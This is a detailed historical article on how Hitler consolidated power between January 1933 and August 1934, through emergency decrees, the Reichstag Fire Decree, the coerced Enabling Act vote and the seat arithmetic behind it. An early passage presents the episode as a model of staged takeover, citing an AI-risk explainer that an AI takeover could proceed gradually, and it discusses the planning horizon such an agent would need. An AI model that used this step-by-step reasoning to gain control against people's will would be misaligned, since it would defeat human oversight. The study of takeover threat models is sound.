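# The Nazi Consolidation of Power, January 1933 to August 1934, as a Model of Staged Takeover

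## What happened between January 1933 and August 1934?

Between January 1933 and August 1934, Adolf Hitler, leader of the National Socialist German Workers' Party (the Nazis), went from leading a coalition cabinet to ruling Germany alone. President Paul von Hindenburg appointed him chancellor, the head of the German government, on 30 January 1933. When Hindenburg died on 2 August 1934, Hitler added the president's powers to his own. In the eighteen months between, the Nazis neutralized most of the people and institutions that could have blocked them: the opposition parties, the parliament, the state governments, the trade unions and finally rivals inside their own movement. Country Studies' *The Consolidation of Power*, a Library of Congress overview, describes the method as a combination of legal procedure, persuasion and terror.

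The main steps, with days counted from Hitler's appointment, were these:

| Day | Date | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 January 1933 | Hindenburg appoints Hitler chancellor |
| 29 | 28 February 1933 | The Reichstag Fire Decree, an emergency decree, suspends basic rights |
| 34 | 5 March 1933 | The Nazis win 43.9% of the vote in a national election |
| 52 | 23 March 1933 | Parliament passes the Enabling Act, which lets the cabinet make laws alone |
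| 92 | 2 May 1933 | Nazi squads seize the trade unions' offices |
| 165 | 14 July 1933 | A law makes the Nazi Party the only party in Germany |
| 365 | 30 January 1934 | A law abolishes the parliaments of the German states |
| 516 | 30 June 1934 | Hitler has leaders of the SA, the party's own paramilitary force, and other rivals killed |
| 549 | 2 August 1934 | Hindenburg dies and Hitler takes over the presidency |

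This kind of sequence is a staged takeover, in which someone gains control through steps that each make the next one easier. The Enabling Act, for example, needed a two-thirds majority in parliament, and by the day of the vote all 81 Communist members were under arrest, in hiding or in exile, according to *National Socialism (1933–1945)*, a history published by the Bundestag, Germany's present parliament. The case is also an executive coup, or self-coup, in which someone who already heads the government seizes full power by removing the checks on the office. Hitler had tried the more familiar sort of coup in Munich in November 1923, with armed men and from outside the government, but it failed and he was sentenced to prison.

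A planning horizon is how far ahead an agent must choose its actions for a plan to work. A plan worked out in full on the first day would have needed a horizon of 549 days, but someone who chose each step only after the last one had succeeded could have managed with a much shorter one.

Writers on AI risk cite the German case because it is a well-documented takeover that ran largely through existing offices, votes and decrees. In *Gradual AI Disempowerment*, an explainer for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with AI risk, Eisenpress (2024) points out that Hitler "did not become a dictator overnight". Eisenpress sees nothing to stop an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control over a society against the will of its people, from following a similar path. The passage is a few sentences long and does not examine how one step led to the next, and "gradual" is a loose word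 for a process in which the Nazis outlawed every rival party within six months.

### How the Weimar constitution worked

In January 1933, Germany still had the Weimar constitution of 1919. Voters elected the national parliament, the Reichstag, for four years by proportional representation. The Reichstag passed laws and approved the budget. Voters also directly elected a president for seven years. The president appointed the chancellor, but a Reichstag majority could bring down the chancellor's government. The Bundestag's *The Weimar Republic (1918–1933)* explains that the president had extensive powers because the office was supposed to be a counterweight to parliament. The president could dissolve the Reichstag and, when public safety was in danger, issue emergency decrees with the force of law.

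Germany was also a federation. Each state had its own parliament, government and police, and the state governments sent delegates to a second national chamber, the Reichsrat. If the Reichsrat objected to a bill, the Reichstag needed a two-thirds majority to override it. Amending the constitution took a two-thirds majority in both chambers. In the Reichstag, two-thirds of all members had to be present, and two-thirds of those present had to vote in favour. A bloc with slightly more than a third of the seats could therefore stop any amendment by voting against it or staying away.

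Article 48 set out the president's emergency powers. Its first paragraph let the president use armed force against a state that failed in its duties under national law. Its second let the president take the measures needed to restore public safety and order when they were seriously disturbed or endangered, including calling on the army and temporarily suspending certain basic rights. The chancellor or a responsible minister had to countersign each decree, and the Reichstag could annul it by a simple majority.

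Neither check held against a president determined to evade it. Dyzenhaus (1997), in *Legal Theory in the Collapse of Weimar*, traces this weakness to the way Article 48 worked together with Article 25, which governed dissolution. The president chose the cabinet that countersigned his decrees. If the Reichstag objected, he dissolved it, and until voters elected a new one, no parliament could annul a decree or dismiss a minister. Article 25 allowed him to dissolve the Reichstag "only once on the same ground", but he could easily find another. An election had to follow within sixty days, which limited each period without a parliament but did not prevent another. Dyzenhaus follows Arnold Brecht, a senior official of the Republic, in arguing that the breadth of the emergency powers mattered less than the possibility of using them without control.

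### Government by decree, 1930 to 1932

German chancellors began governing without a parliamentary majority three years before Hitler took office. In March 1930 the last cabinet with a majority in the Reichstag fell apart. The Social Democrats on its left and the business-minded German People's Party on its right could not agree on how much more money unemployment insurance should get, according to the Deutsches Historisches Museum's *The Weimar Republic*. President Hindenburg, a retired field marshal with little fondness for parliaments, then asked Heinrich Brüning of the Catholic Centre Party to govern without a majority by relying on the president's powers.

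The arrangement met its first serious test that summer, and the chronicle *July 1930*, by the association Weimarer Republik e.V., gives the votes. On 16 July the Reichstag voted 256 to 193 against Brüning's bill to cover the budget deficit, and Hindenburg put a modified version into force by decree. Two days later the Reichstag voted 236 to 221 to annul the decree, as was its right. Hindenburg immediately dissolved the Reichstag, and Brüning's measures were reissued in a new decree, even though parliament had done everything the constitution allowed to stop them.

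The election that followed made a return to normal government harder. The Nazis went from 12 seats to 107 and the Communists from 54 to 77, and neither would join a coalition. The Social Democrats feared something worse would replace Brüning, so they refused to support no-confidence motions and let the decrees stand. The Reichstag held 94 sittings in 1930 and 13 in 1932. German History in Documents and Images' *Caricature of Heinrich Brüning (July 11, 1930)* presents a cartoon about Brüning's reliance on decrees and notes that the framers had meant Article 48 for the rarest of cases, but it had become a regular tool of government.

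Historians call these governments presidential cabinets. Brüning, in the Bundestag's judgement, still felt committed to democracy, but Franz von Papen, who replaced him in June 1932, and General Kurt von Schleicher, who replaced Papen that December, openly worked to end the Republic. A presidential cabinet had little need of the Reichstag. On 12 September 1932, 512 of the 560 members voting supported a Communist motion against Papen's government. According to Weimarer Republik e.V., the vote had no legal effect because Hermann Göring, the Nazi who presided over the chamber, had held it in defiance of Hindenburg's order dissolving the Reichstag. Papen stayed in office, and Germany prepared for another election.

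### The removal of the Prussian government, July 1932

Papen had already used the emergency powers against Prussia, the state that held nearly two-thirds of Germany's people and territory. Its governing coalition, led by the Social Democrats, had lost its majority in a state election in April 1932. The coalition stayed in office as a caretaker, partly because it had changed the rules just before the vote so that only an absolute majority could choose a new prime minister. The Nazis and Communists together could block any other government but would not work with each other, so no new government replaced the coalition.

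According to Dyzenhaus, Papen and Schleicher, then the minister of defence, next had the national government lift a ban on the SA in mid-June while leaving a similar ban on the Communists' fighting league in force. Two weeks later the government forbade the states to impose their own bans. The street battles that followed killed 99 people and wounded more than 1,000. On 14 July Papen obtained a decree from Hindenburg authorising the removal of the Prussian government, but he held it back until the violence gave him a reason to use it. Three days later the worst of the fights killed 17 people in Altona, near Hamburg. The official charge was that the Prussian ministers were conspiring with the Communists against the Nazis, which Dyzenhaus calls a wholly contrived pretext.

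The *Ordinance of the President Regarding the Restoration of Public Safety and Order* (1932), which took effect on 20 July, used Article 48 to make the chancellor commissioner for Prussia. The commissioner could dismiss the Prussian ministers, take over the prime minister's duties and put other people in charge of the ministries. Papen, as chancellor, countersigned the decree that gave him these powers. A second decree that day placed Berlin and the surrounding province under military emergency rule and suspended seven articles of the constitution there, including those protecting personal liberty, free speech and assembly. The Reichstag Fire Decree later suspended the same seven articles nationwide.

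The Prussian ministers considered armed resistance but decided against it because they expected to lose and, as Social Democrats, felt bound to act legally. They went to the constitutional court instead. On 25 July the court refused to suspend the decree while it considered the case. In its final ruling, on 25 October, it held that Prussia could still act as a state in national affairs, for instance through its delegates in the Reichsrat, but left the commissioner in control of Prussia's internal administration. By then the commissioner's staff had spent three months replacing senior officials and police chiefs.

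The episode set a legal precedent, because a court had accepted that a chancellor could take over a state government by presidential decree on grounds of public disorder, even disorder that his own measures had encouraged. Its practical effects were at least as large. It removed what Dyzenhaus considers the most important base of institutional resistance to the Nazis, and it meant that the next chancellor would find the police of the largest state already under national control. The Social Democrats lost their last means of influencing national policy, according to Weimarer Republik e.V.'s *July 1932*, and were politically isolated from then on.

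It is harder to say how much a different ruling would have changed. Dyzenhaus concedes that its direct effect might have been small, but argues that it would have damaged the appearance of legality that Papen, Schleicher and Hindenburg all wanted to keep. His argument holds only if courts and other institutions could still have altered the course of events in 1932. Dyzenhaus thinks most historians agree that they could, but acknowledges that this is disputed.

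### The Reichstag of November 1932

When Hitler became chancellor, he faced the Reichstag elected on 6 November 1932. The Bundestag's *Reichstagswahlergebnisse und Mandate in der Weimarer Republik* lists the election results and seats.

| Party | Position | Vote | Seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nazi Party | Nationalist, racist and antisemitic | 33.1% | 196 |
| Social Democrats | Moderate left, loyal to the Republic | 20.4% | 121 |
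| Communists | For a dictatorship on the Soviet model | 16.9% | 100 |
| Centre Party | Catholic | 11.9% | 70 |
| German National People's Party | Conservative and monarchist | 8.7% | 52 |
| Bavarian People's Party | Bavarian offshoot of the Centre | 3.1% | 20 |
| German People's Party | Centre-right liberal | 1.9% | 11 |
| German State Party | Centre-left liberal | 1.0% | 2 |
| Others | | 2.6% | 12 |
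| Total | | | 584 |

The Nazis were the largest party, but they were losing ground, down from 37.4% of the vote and 230 seats in July. They and the Communists together held 296 seats, more than the 293 needed for a majority, so the other parties could not have formed a majority government even if they had all agreed on one. The Bundestag counts the Social Democrats, the Centre and the State Party (which it lists under its earlier name) as the Republic's unreserved supporters. Their combined share of the vote had fallen from around 70% in January 1919 to a third.

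Even with the German National People's Party, whose members joined the new cabinet, the Nazis had only 248 seats in the Reichstag, 45 short of a majority. Changing the constitution would have taken 390 votes with every member present. So when Hindenburg appointed Hitler chancellor on 30 January 1933, Hitler headed another presidential cabinet, dependent on the president's signature as Papen's and Schleicher's had been.

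## How did a chancellor without a majority gain emergency powers in four weeks?

Hitler's first attempt to take power relied on force. On 8 November 1923 he and several hundred armed SA men broke into a political meeting in a Munich beer hall and proclaimed a national revolution. He was counting on the Bavarian army and police to join a march on Berlin, but they stayed loyal to the government. The next day police fired on his column and the putsch collapsed. A Munich court sentenced him to five years for high treason, but he was free by the end of 1924.

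According to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum, the Nazis began competing in elections in the mid-1920s to undermine democracy from within. On 25 September 1930, eleven days after an election gave his party 107 seats, Hitler testified before Germany's supreme court at the trial of three army officers accused of spreading Nazism in the ranks. According to *How Hitler Used Democracy to Take Power* (Ryback, 2024), he vowed to destroy democracy through the democratic process. When the judge asked whether he meant by constitutional means only, he answered "Jawohl". He also told the court that heads would roll once his movement had won.

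This legality strategy ruled out attacks on the state but allowed SA men to keep fighting Communists and Social Democrats in the streets. Many SA men would have preferred to seize power outright. The Nazis' best result in a free election was 37.4%, in July 1932, so Hitler needed Hindenburg to appoint him. On 13 August 1932 Hindenburg offered him only the vice-chancellorship. Hitler demanded a government without coalition partners, and the meeting ended in less than twenty minutes, according to a review of three histories of the period in The New York Review of Books. In November Hindenburg proposed a coalition with a parliamentary majority. Hitler again refused, because he wanted to govern by presidential decree.

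### The bargain of January 1933

By the new year this all-or-nothing approach seemed to have failed. The Nazis had lost two million votes in November and were deep in debt. Gregor Strasser, who ran the party's organisation and wanted to compromise, had resigned his posts on 8 December. The historian Gordon Craig, reviewing Turner's *Hitler's Thirty Days to Power* (1997) in The New York Review of Books, notes that respected journals were calling Hitler a spent force on 1 January. Turner attributes the reversal to luck and to the passions and follies of a few men around the president.

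Papen was the most active of them. He blamed Schleicher for losing the chancellorship and wanted revenge and a way back into government. On 4 January he met Hitler secretly at the house of a Cologne banker, Kurt von Schröder. They agreed to replace Schleicher with a cabinet of Nazis and conservatives that would rule by emergency decree and destroy the parties of the left, but each wanted to lead it. Papen then told Hindenburg, falsely, that Hitler no longer insisted on being chancellor. Hindenburg let him continue the talks without telling Schleicher, who was still chancellor.

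Hindenburg, who was 85, disliked Hitler but liked the idea of a united government of the nationalist right. Since at least November he had wanted a cabinet with a majority, which would also have spared him from putting his own name to every important measure. Papen overcame his last objections by letting him believe that Hitler would govern through parliament, without emergency decrees. This seemed possible because the coalition would have had 318 of the 584 seats if the Centre Party's 70 members had joined the Nazis and the German National People's Party. But Papen had already agreed with Hitler that they would rule by decree.

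Alfred Hugenberg, a press owner who led the German National People's Party, wanted control of economic policy. Papen won him over by offering him the ministries of economics and agriculture, which would make him a sort of economic dictator. Hugenberg's party had gained votes in November while the Nazis lost them, but it did badly in a state election in tiny Lippe in mid-January, where the Nazis recovered some ground. An alliance with Hitler gave men like Hugenberg the mass support for an authoritarian government that they could not win themselves.

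The army's main concern was to avoid fighting the Nazis and the Communists at once. Schleicher had warned that this would happen if Hindenburg suspended the constitution, and that the army could not win. When Schleicher asked at the end of January to dissolve the Reichstag and postpone new elections, Hindenburg cited this warning in refusing. Schleicher resigned on 28 January. He and General Kurt von Hammerstein, the army's commander, wrongly expected Papen to return as chancellor, which they thought would be worse than Hitler taking the post. So the next day Hammerstein promised Hitler the army's support if he needed it, and said he hoped Schleicher could stay on as minister of defence. A careless remark by one of Schleicher's associates about calling out the Potsdam garrison started rumours of a military coup. Papen used the rumours to hurry everyone into agreement, and Hindenburg gave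 the defence ministry to General Werner von Blomberg, who favoured a cabinet under Hitler.

### Why three Nazis seemed containable

Conservatives had believed for some time that holding office would tame the Nazis. Beck and Jones explain in *The Nazi Seizure of Power in Historical and Historiographical Perspective* that Schleicher expected the responsibility of governing to remove the advantages of opposition and make the party more moderate, as it had done with the Social Democrats. Schleicher had never meant this to include making Hitler chancellor, but Papen did, and he thought the cabinet's makeup would make it safe.

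Apart from Hitler, only two Nazis got cabinet seats: Wilhelm Frick as minister of the interior and Göring as minister without portfolio. Papen became vice-chancellor and regained the post of commissioner for Prussia, which Schleicher had taken over as chancellor. Conservatives held the foreign, finance, defence, justice and economics ministries, and any emergency decree needed the signature of a president who trusted Papen. Even Frick's ministry looked harmless, since the states ran nearly all of Germany's police. Papen told Ewald von Kleist-Schmenzin, a conservative acquaintance who warned him of the danger, that in two months they would have pushed Hitler "so far into a corner that he'll squeal".

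Two concessions undid these arrangements. Hitler had wanted to be commissioner for Prussia, but in the talks of 29 January he accepted Papen in the post, and in return Göring took charge of the Prussian interior ministry. Papen was formally Göring's superior, but the police of Prussia, the largest state, took their orders from the interior minister. Only six months earlier, Papen had removed the Social Democrats who ran the police.

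The other concession was a new election. Hugenberg opposed it because an election run by a Nazi chancellor could only strengthen the Nazis against his own party. He was still arguing on the morning of 30 January while Hindenburg waited to swear the ministers in. Hugenberg gave way after Hitler promised that the cabinet would stay the same whatever the result. At the first cabinet meeting that afternoon, Hugenberg suggested banning the Communist Party and cancelling its seats instead. Without the 100 Communists elected in November, the coalition's 248 members would have been a majority of the remaining 484. Hitler replied that a ban might provoke a general strike, and he insisted on the election.

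Brüning and Papen had both dissolved the Reichstag in response to hostile votes. For Hitler, a dissolution could also win extra seats, and it would free him from parliamentary control for five weeks, before he had faced the Reichstag elected in November.

### February, step by step

On 31 January Hitler held brief talks with the Centre Party about joining the coalition, then declared them a failure. This let him argue that no working majority was possible, and on 1 February Hindenburg dissolved the Reichstag and called an election for 5 March. On 3 February Hitler privately told the army's senior commanders that he meant to rearm Germany and would keep the army out of the struggle at home.

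Karl Dietrich Bracher divides the takeover into stages, a division Beck and Jones still find useful. He treats the weeks up to 28 February as a separate stage, in which the Nazi leaders were still testing what they could get away with. Several of their measures built on tools that earlier governments had used.

The first emergency decree came on 4 February, five days after Papen's assurance that Hitler would need none. The Decree for the Protection of the German People, which Hindenburg issued under Article 48, let the authorities ban meetings and newspapers on broadly worded grounds, such as a danger to public safety or insults to state institutions. Earlier governments had issued decrees against political violence with similar powers, but this one applied during an election campaign, and the officials who enforced it in Prussia answered to Göring. He could close a Social Democratic paper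 for several days mid-campaign, and the paper lost those days even if a court later ruled against him.

On 6 February, Hindenburg issued a second decree that transferred the Prussian ministers' remaining powers to Papen as commissioner, completing the takeover Papen had begun the previous July. The decree plainly disregarded the constitutional court's ruling, which had left the Social Democratic ministers the right to represent Prussia in national affairs. Prussia would also elect a new state parliament on 5 March.

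Göring meanwhile replaced police chiefs. On 17 February he told the Prussian police to avoid any appearance of hostility towards the SA, the SS (then a smaller Nazi force) and the Stahlhelm, a conservative veterans' league, and to use their firearms when necessary against "organisations hostile to the state". He promised to protect officers who fired, whatever the consequences, and threatened to discipline those who held back out of misplaced consideration. An officer deciding whether to intervene in a brawl between the SA and Social Democrats now had good reason to fear that acting against the SA would harm his career.

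On 20 February about two dozen leading industrialists came to Göring's official residence in Berlin. According to evidence presented by prosecutors at Nuremberg, Hitler told them that private enterprise could not survive in a democracy, and Göring said the coming election would surely be the last for ten years, probably for a hundred. The banker Hjalmar Schacht then asked for three million marks. The pledges rescued a party that had run out of campaign money. They came three weeks after Hitler took office, so they do not explain how he became chancellor. But the donors had heard from the government that it did not intend to hold another free vote.

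Two days later Göring enrolled some 50,000 members of the SA, the SS and the Stahlhelm as auxiliary police in Prussia. Most kept their own uniforms and added a white armband. The official reason was left-wing violence. From 22 February, SA men could beat up Communists as policemen rather than as private citizens committing an offence. The police were also the force most likely to fire on the SA, as they had in ending the putsch of 1923, and adding SA men to their ranks removed much of that risk.

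### The decree of 28 February

Shortly after nine in the evening on 27 February, six days before the election, passers-by heard breaking glass at the Reichstag building and then saw flames. The fire destroyed the debating chamber. Inside the building, police arrested Marinus van der Lubbe, a 24-year-old Dutch journeyman stonemason and former Communist, who was carrying firelighters. Hitler, Göring and Joseph Goebbels, the party's propaganda chief, arrived while the building was still burning and declared the fire the work of the Communists. History News Network's *What Really Caused the Reichstag Fire* notes that the arrests began before firefighters had put out the fire.

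The cabinet met the next morning. As Evans points out in *The Conspiracists*, it still had a non-Nazi majority, yet it approved an emergency decree that abolished civil liberties throughout Germany. Frick had worked up the draft overnight. Hindenburg signed it the same day, and Hitler, Frick and the conservative minister of justice, Franz Gürtner, countersigned. Its preamble gave the purpose as defence against Communist acts of violence endangering the state. The six sections did the following:

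| Section | Effect |
|---|---|
| 1 | Suspends seven articles of the constitution until further notice: personal liberty, the inviolability of the home, privacy of post and telephone, free expression, assembly, association and property |
| 2 | Lets the national government temporarily take over the powers of a state's highest authorities if the state fails to take the measures needed to restore public safety and order |
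| 3 | Obliges state and local authorities to obey orders the national government issues under section 2 |
| 4 | Sets fines and prison terms for disobeying or inciting others to disobey, and death if the offence costs a life |
| 5 | Extends the death penalty to crimes such as high treason and arson, and adds penalties up to death for plotting to kill the president or ministers, serious armed rioting and taking political hostages |
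| 6 | Brings the decree into force on the day of its publication |

Section 1 suspended a list of rights and, in the translation published as *President's Ordinance to Protect Nation and State* (1933), permitted restrictions on them "outside of the limits generally set by law". Police could search a house without a warrant or hold a person without charge, even where ordinary statutes prohibited it. The preamble mentioned only Communists, but section 1 was not limited to them. On 3 March Göring instructed the Prussian police that they could also use the decree against people who worked with Communists or supported their aims even indirectly.

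The decree of 28 February suspended the same seven articles as the July 1932 decree for the Berlin area. The earlier decree had put the army in charge and lasted less than a week, while the new one covered the whole country, left enforcement to the police and had no end date. The decree of 4 February had allowed the police to detain people suspected of certain offences for up to three months, with a right to challenge the detention in court. The decree of 28 February set no limit on detention and provided no hearing. It became the basis of protective custody, which meant police detention without charge or trial.

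Section 2 let the cabinet, rather than the president, decide that a state was failing to keep order. To remove the Prussian government in 1932, Papen had needed an ordinance from Hindenburg naming that state. The cabinet used its new power against the remaining state governments within days of the election. Hindenburg could have revoked the decree at any time but never did, and there was no Reichstag to annul it.

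Police and auxiliaries arrested about 4,000 Communists in the first days, many of them from lists the police had drawn up before Hitler took office. They arrested the party's leader, Ernst Thälmann, on 3 March. By the end of April the Prussian police alone had taken roughly 25,000 people into protective custody, and Evans estimates that more than 100,000 opponents across Germany were sent to concentration camps by the summer. These totals exclude people whom SA men held secretly in cellars and improvised prisons.

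### Who set the fire?

The Nazis blamed the fire on a Communist conspiracy and tried van der Lubbe alongside four Communists, including Ernst Torgler, the party's leader in the Reichstag. The supreme court acquitted all four in December 1933 for lack of evidence. *Before the Reich Court in Leipzig*, from German History in Documents and Images, reports that the court still insisted there had been a Communist plot and that the emergency decree was justified. The government guillotined van der Lubbe under a law it had passed after the fire and backdated. No serious historian now accepts the Communist plot, but historians disagree about whether van der Lubbe acted alone or Nazis were involved.

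In 1933, Communist exiles published a book accusing the Nazis of setting the Reichstag fire. It claimed that SA men had entered the building through a tunnel from Göring's residence. Fritz Tobias, a West German official and amateur historian, challenged this account in a series of magazine articles that began in 1959 and then in a book. Evans, who thinks Tobias was right, sets out the main points. Van der Lubbe always said he had acted alone. Investigators found no traces of flammable liquid or containers. The experts who told the court that several people must have prepared the fire knew it would be dangerous to say otherwise. Steam pipes made the tunnel almost impassable, and arsonists using it would not easily explain the breaking glass that passers-by heard. Some of the later evidence of Nazi guilt, including supposed interviews with Hitler from 1931, turned out to be forged.

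The most substantial recent case against the single-culprit account comes from the historian Benjamin Carter Hett. In a note to *This Story Is about Something Fundamental* (2015), Hett considers it established beyond a reasonable doubt that one man with van der Lubbe's time and equipment could not have set the fire that destroyed the chamber, and more likely than not, on circumstantial evidence, that a group of SA men under Hans Georg Gewehr set it. He also argues that former Nazi police officials developed the single-culprit story after the war to protect themselves, and cites a 1963 memorandum as proof that Tobias wrote his book on official assignment to defend one of them.

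Evans accepts that SA men had trained with kerosene and rags, which they used to burn advertising columns carrying anti-Nazi posters, but he sees no link between this and the Reichstag fire. Tobias was a lifelong Social Democrat, though Hett answers that plenty of Social Democrats shielded former Nazis after the war. Even if Hett is right about the motive, that would be a reason to check Tobias's evidence more carefully, not to think the SA set the fire. The central question is whether one man with firelighters could have set a large chamber ablaze in the short time available. Experts have disagreed about that since 1933, and nobody can now repeat the conditions.

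In 2019 German newspapers published a sworn statement that Hans-Martin Lennings, a former SA man, had made in 1955. According to DW's *New report casts doubt on Reichstag fire* (2019), Lennings said that he and his unit had driven van der Lubbe to the Reichstag and noticed smoke when they arrived. If true, this would settle the matter in Hett's favour, but it is one man's account, given 22 years later, and no court tested it. In January 2023 researchers exhumed van der Lubbe's remains, partly because his apathy at the trial had led people to suspect he was drugged. They confirmed his identity and found no trace of drugs, but Wikiwand's encyclopedia entry *Marinus van der Lubbe* says the remains had decayed too far to rule drugs out.

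Most historians still think van der Lubbe set the Reichstag fire alone, as Hett acknowledges, and the direct evidence favours that view. Who set the fire matters more for judging whether the Nazis planned or improvised their steps than for explaining how they got the decree. Göring had the Prussian police and his auxiliaries before the fire, Hindenburg had already signed one decree against the opposition press, and the conservative ministers agreed to the next one within a day, without waiting for an investigation.

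### The election of 5 March

The government left the Communists on the ballot because a ban before the vote would probably have sent many of their supporters to the Social Democrats. Otherwise, it did what it could to stop its opponents from campaigning. Police broke up meetings and closed newspapers, SA men in armbands patrolled the streets, and the Nazis controlled the radio. Turnout was close to 89%. The Nazis won 43.9% of the vote and 288 of 647 seats, while the Social Democrats still won 120 seats and the Communists 81.

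Although the Nazis controlled the police and had jailed many of their rivals, 56% of voters chose other parties. With the 52 seats of Hugenberg's party and its allies, the coalition had 340, 16 more than the 324 it needed for a majority. On these figures, Hitler still could not win a vote in the Reichstag without Hugenberg. But that depended on the Communists taking their seats, and the decree gave the police the means to stop them. Without the Communists, the chamber had 566 members, and the Nazis' 288 were a majority on their own.

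## Why did parliament vote to give up its powers?

After the election of 5 March, the coalition had the votes to pass ordinary laws, and it could govern by decree as long as Hindenburg signed. An enabling act, a law letting the government legislate in parliament's place, would free Hitler from relying on either parliament or the president. On 7 March he told the cabinet that he regarded the election as a revolution and needed such an act. Because the act would let the cabinet depart from the constitution, it required the same two-thirds majority as a constitutional amendment, which the coalition did not have. The Reichstag passed it on 23 March by 444 votes to 94, with 109 members absent.

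Germany had passed enabling acts before 1933. *Das Ermächtigungsgesetz vom 24. März 1933*, by the jurist Schneider (1953), traces them to August 1914, when the Reichstag handed over wide economic powers for the duration of the war. Two more followed in late 1923, during the great inflation. The 1933 Act took part of its official title, the Law to Remedy the Distress of People and Reich, from one of them. The Reichstag had also largely stopped legislating. It passed 98 laws in 1930, 34 in 1931 and 5 in 1932, when Hindenburg issued 60 emergency decrees.

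### What the Act allowed

Cabinet minutes in Morsey's document collection, *Das »Ermächtigungsgesetz« vom 24. März 1933* (2010), show how the bill's scope widened. On 15 March Frick proposed a text close to the 1923 model, which would have let the government take whatever measures it thought the emergency required. By 20 March the draft let the cabinet make laws with the same standing as parliament's.

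The final text, reproduced in German History in Documents and Images' *The Enabling Act (March 24, 1933)*, has five articles. Article 1 let the cabinet pass national laws, including the budget and laws on government borrowing. Article 2 let those laws depart from the constitution, provided they did not affect the Reichstag and the Reichsrat as institutions. It left the president's powers unchanged. Article 3 had the chancellor prepare and publish the laws, and exempted them from the constitution's rules on legislation. Article 4 let the government make treaties that affected national legislation without parliament's consent. Article 5 brought the Act into force at once and set it to expire on 1 April 1937, or sooner if another cabinet replaced the present one.

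Schneider describes the guarantees for the two chambers and the president as concessions that the government needed to get the bill passed. The guarantees were weak even as written, since Article 2 protected the existence of the Reichstag but not its powers or the parties in it. Hitler later broke each of the Act's limits or made it meaningless.

The president's position was weaker than Article 2 suggested, because the new laws did not need his signature, which the conservatives had counted on in January to keep Hitler in check. On 15 March Hugenberg asked whether Hindenburg would have a part in making the laws. Otto Meissner, who ran the president's office, answered that this was unnecessary and that Hindenburg would not ask for it. Gürtner, the conservative minister of justice, was dismayed, and Papen said he would intervene. Three days later Frick's draft still left the president out,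 and the cabinet approved it on 20 March.

### The bargain with the Centre Party

The government looked to the Catholic Centre Party, which had 73 seats, for the missing votes. On 7 March Göring suggested telling the party that all its civil servants would lose their posts unless it supported the Act. According to Göring, an official of the party's group in the Prussian parliament had offered before the election to cooperate if the government stopped replacing officials.

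Ludwig Kaas, the priest who chaired the Centre Party, met Hitler on 20 and 22 March with two colleagues. Kaas wanted a role for the president in the new laws, a committee to examine them, and a list of subjects the Enabling Act would not cover. Hitler said Hindenburg could dismiss him at any time. He promised not to use the Act against the churches, the schools or the states, to preserve judges' security of tenure, and to spare civil servants who belonged to the Centre. He also said that if he did not get the Act, he would declare a state of emergency and carry out his measures anyway.

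Kaas objected that only three people had heard these promises, and asked for something he could show the public. Hitler replied that Frick would supply a written statement. That evening a small group including former chancellor Brüning wrote down the party's demands and sent them to the chancellery.

Hitler worked many of these demands into his speech to the Reichstag the next day, but altered some. The Centre had asked him to deny any plan to interfere with judges' independence. He said instead that their security of tenure had to be matched by "elasticity" in their verdicts, for the good of society. He had less to change on equality before the law, since the Centre's own draft claimed it only for those who supported the government's fight against subversion. Morsey prints the demands and the promises side by side, and nothing in the speech matches the demand for a committee.

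The written guarantee never came. Morsey notes that Centre members were still expecting it on 24 March, the day after the vote. In 1947, Brüning recalled that the letter was to promise the repeal of the parts of the Reichstag Fire Decree that restricted civil liberties. He said that Hitler and Frick had approved the wording orally and that, on the day of the vote, they assured Kaas the letter had already arrived at the Reichstag.

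Brüning placed these exchanges between the bill's three readings. Schneider doubts this, because Kaas announced his party's support during the first reading and the other two took about four minutes together. Schneider thinks the exchanges took place earlier, probably in the three-hour break after Hitler's speech. The content of the letter is uncertain too, because the list of demands that Morsey prints contains nothing about the Reichstag Fire Decree.

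Brüning also described an attempt to amend the bill. Ernst Oberfohren, who led Hugenberg's party in the Reichstag, suggested a clause restoring civil and political freedoms. Brüning and three colleagues drafted it for Hugenberg's party to propose. The plan collapsed when 22 of the party's members threatened to join the Nazis.

### The session of 23 March

The Reichstag met in the Kroll Opera House because the fire had destroyed its own chamber. According to Anne Frank House's *The Enabling Act*, SA and SS men surrounded the building, and more SA men waited inside to intimidate opponents and waverers. Hitler spoke for about an hour. He said a government with a clear majority would seldom need the Act, but he insisted on it all the more. He ended by telling the members to choose between peace and war.

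The Centre's members had already met that morning. Kaas reported on the talks but declined to recommend how to vote. He warned that refusing would have unpleasant consequences for the party, and that the government would then get its way by other means. Brüning called the bill the most monstrous demand ever made of a parliament. He pointed out that nothing guaranteed Hitler's promises, and said he could hardly bring himself to vote for the bill.

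The party met again in the break after Hitler's speech and held a trial vote. One member, Ernst Föhr, noted the result as 57 votes for the bill, 9 against and 5 abstentions. After a long discussion, the minority agreed to follow the majority for the sake of the party.

Otto Wels, the chairman of the Social Democrats, was the only speaker against the bill. He argued that the coalition had won a majority, so it could govern under the constitution and had a duty to do so. He said the government could take the Social Democrats' freedom and lives but not their honour. Hitler returned to the platform to mock him. He told the Social Democrats that he did not want their votes and was asking the Reichstag to grant "what we could have taken anyway".

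Kaas then announced the Centre's support, citing Hitler's promises. Speakers for the Bavarian People's Party and the State Party regretted that the bill did not protect basic rights, but said they would vote for it. The Reichsrat approved the bill that evening without debate or a dissenting vote. Its members took instructions from the state governments, all of which the Nazis controlled by then. Hindenburg signed the Act the next day.

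### Who could have defeated the bill?

The parties voted as follows:

| Party | Seats | For | Against | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nazi Party | 288 | 288 | 0 | 0 |
| German National People's Party and allies | 52 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| Centre Party | 73 | 72 | 0 | 1 |
| Bavarian People's Party | 19 | 19 | 0 | 0 |
| Five small parties | 14 | 13 | 0 | 1 |
| Social Democrats | 120 | 0 | 94 | 26 |
| Communists | 81 | 0 | 0 | 81 |
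| Total | 647 | 444 | 94 | 109 |

The constitution required two-thirds of members to be present for an amendment and two-thirds of those present to vote for it. For this bill, that meant 432 of the 647 members had to attend, and 359 of the 538 who did had to vote in favour.

Göring, who presided, used lower figures. He left out the 81 Communists and gave the Reichstag's membership as 566, which cut the quorum from 432 to 378. He then took two-thirds of 378 and announced that 252 votes would have been enough. Schneider shows that he was wrong on both points. The Communists had been validly elected, and the cabinet did not cancel their seats until 31 March, with a law it passed under the Enabling Act. The two-thirds majority also had to be calculated from the number of members present, not from the quorum. Neither mistake affected the outcome, because the bill met the correct requirements for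 both the quorum and the majority.

The Centre Party could not have defeated the bill on its own, as this table shows:

| Case | Present | Votes needed | Votes for | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The actual vote | 538 | 359 | 444 | Passes |
| The Centre votes no | 538 | 359 | 372 | Passes |
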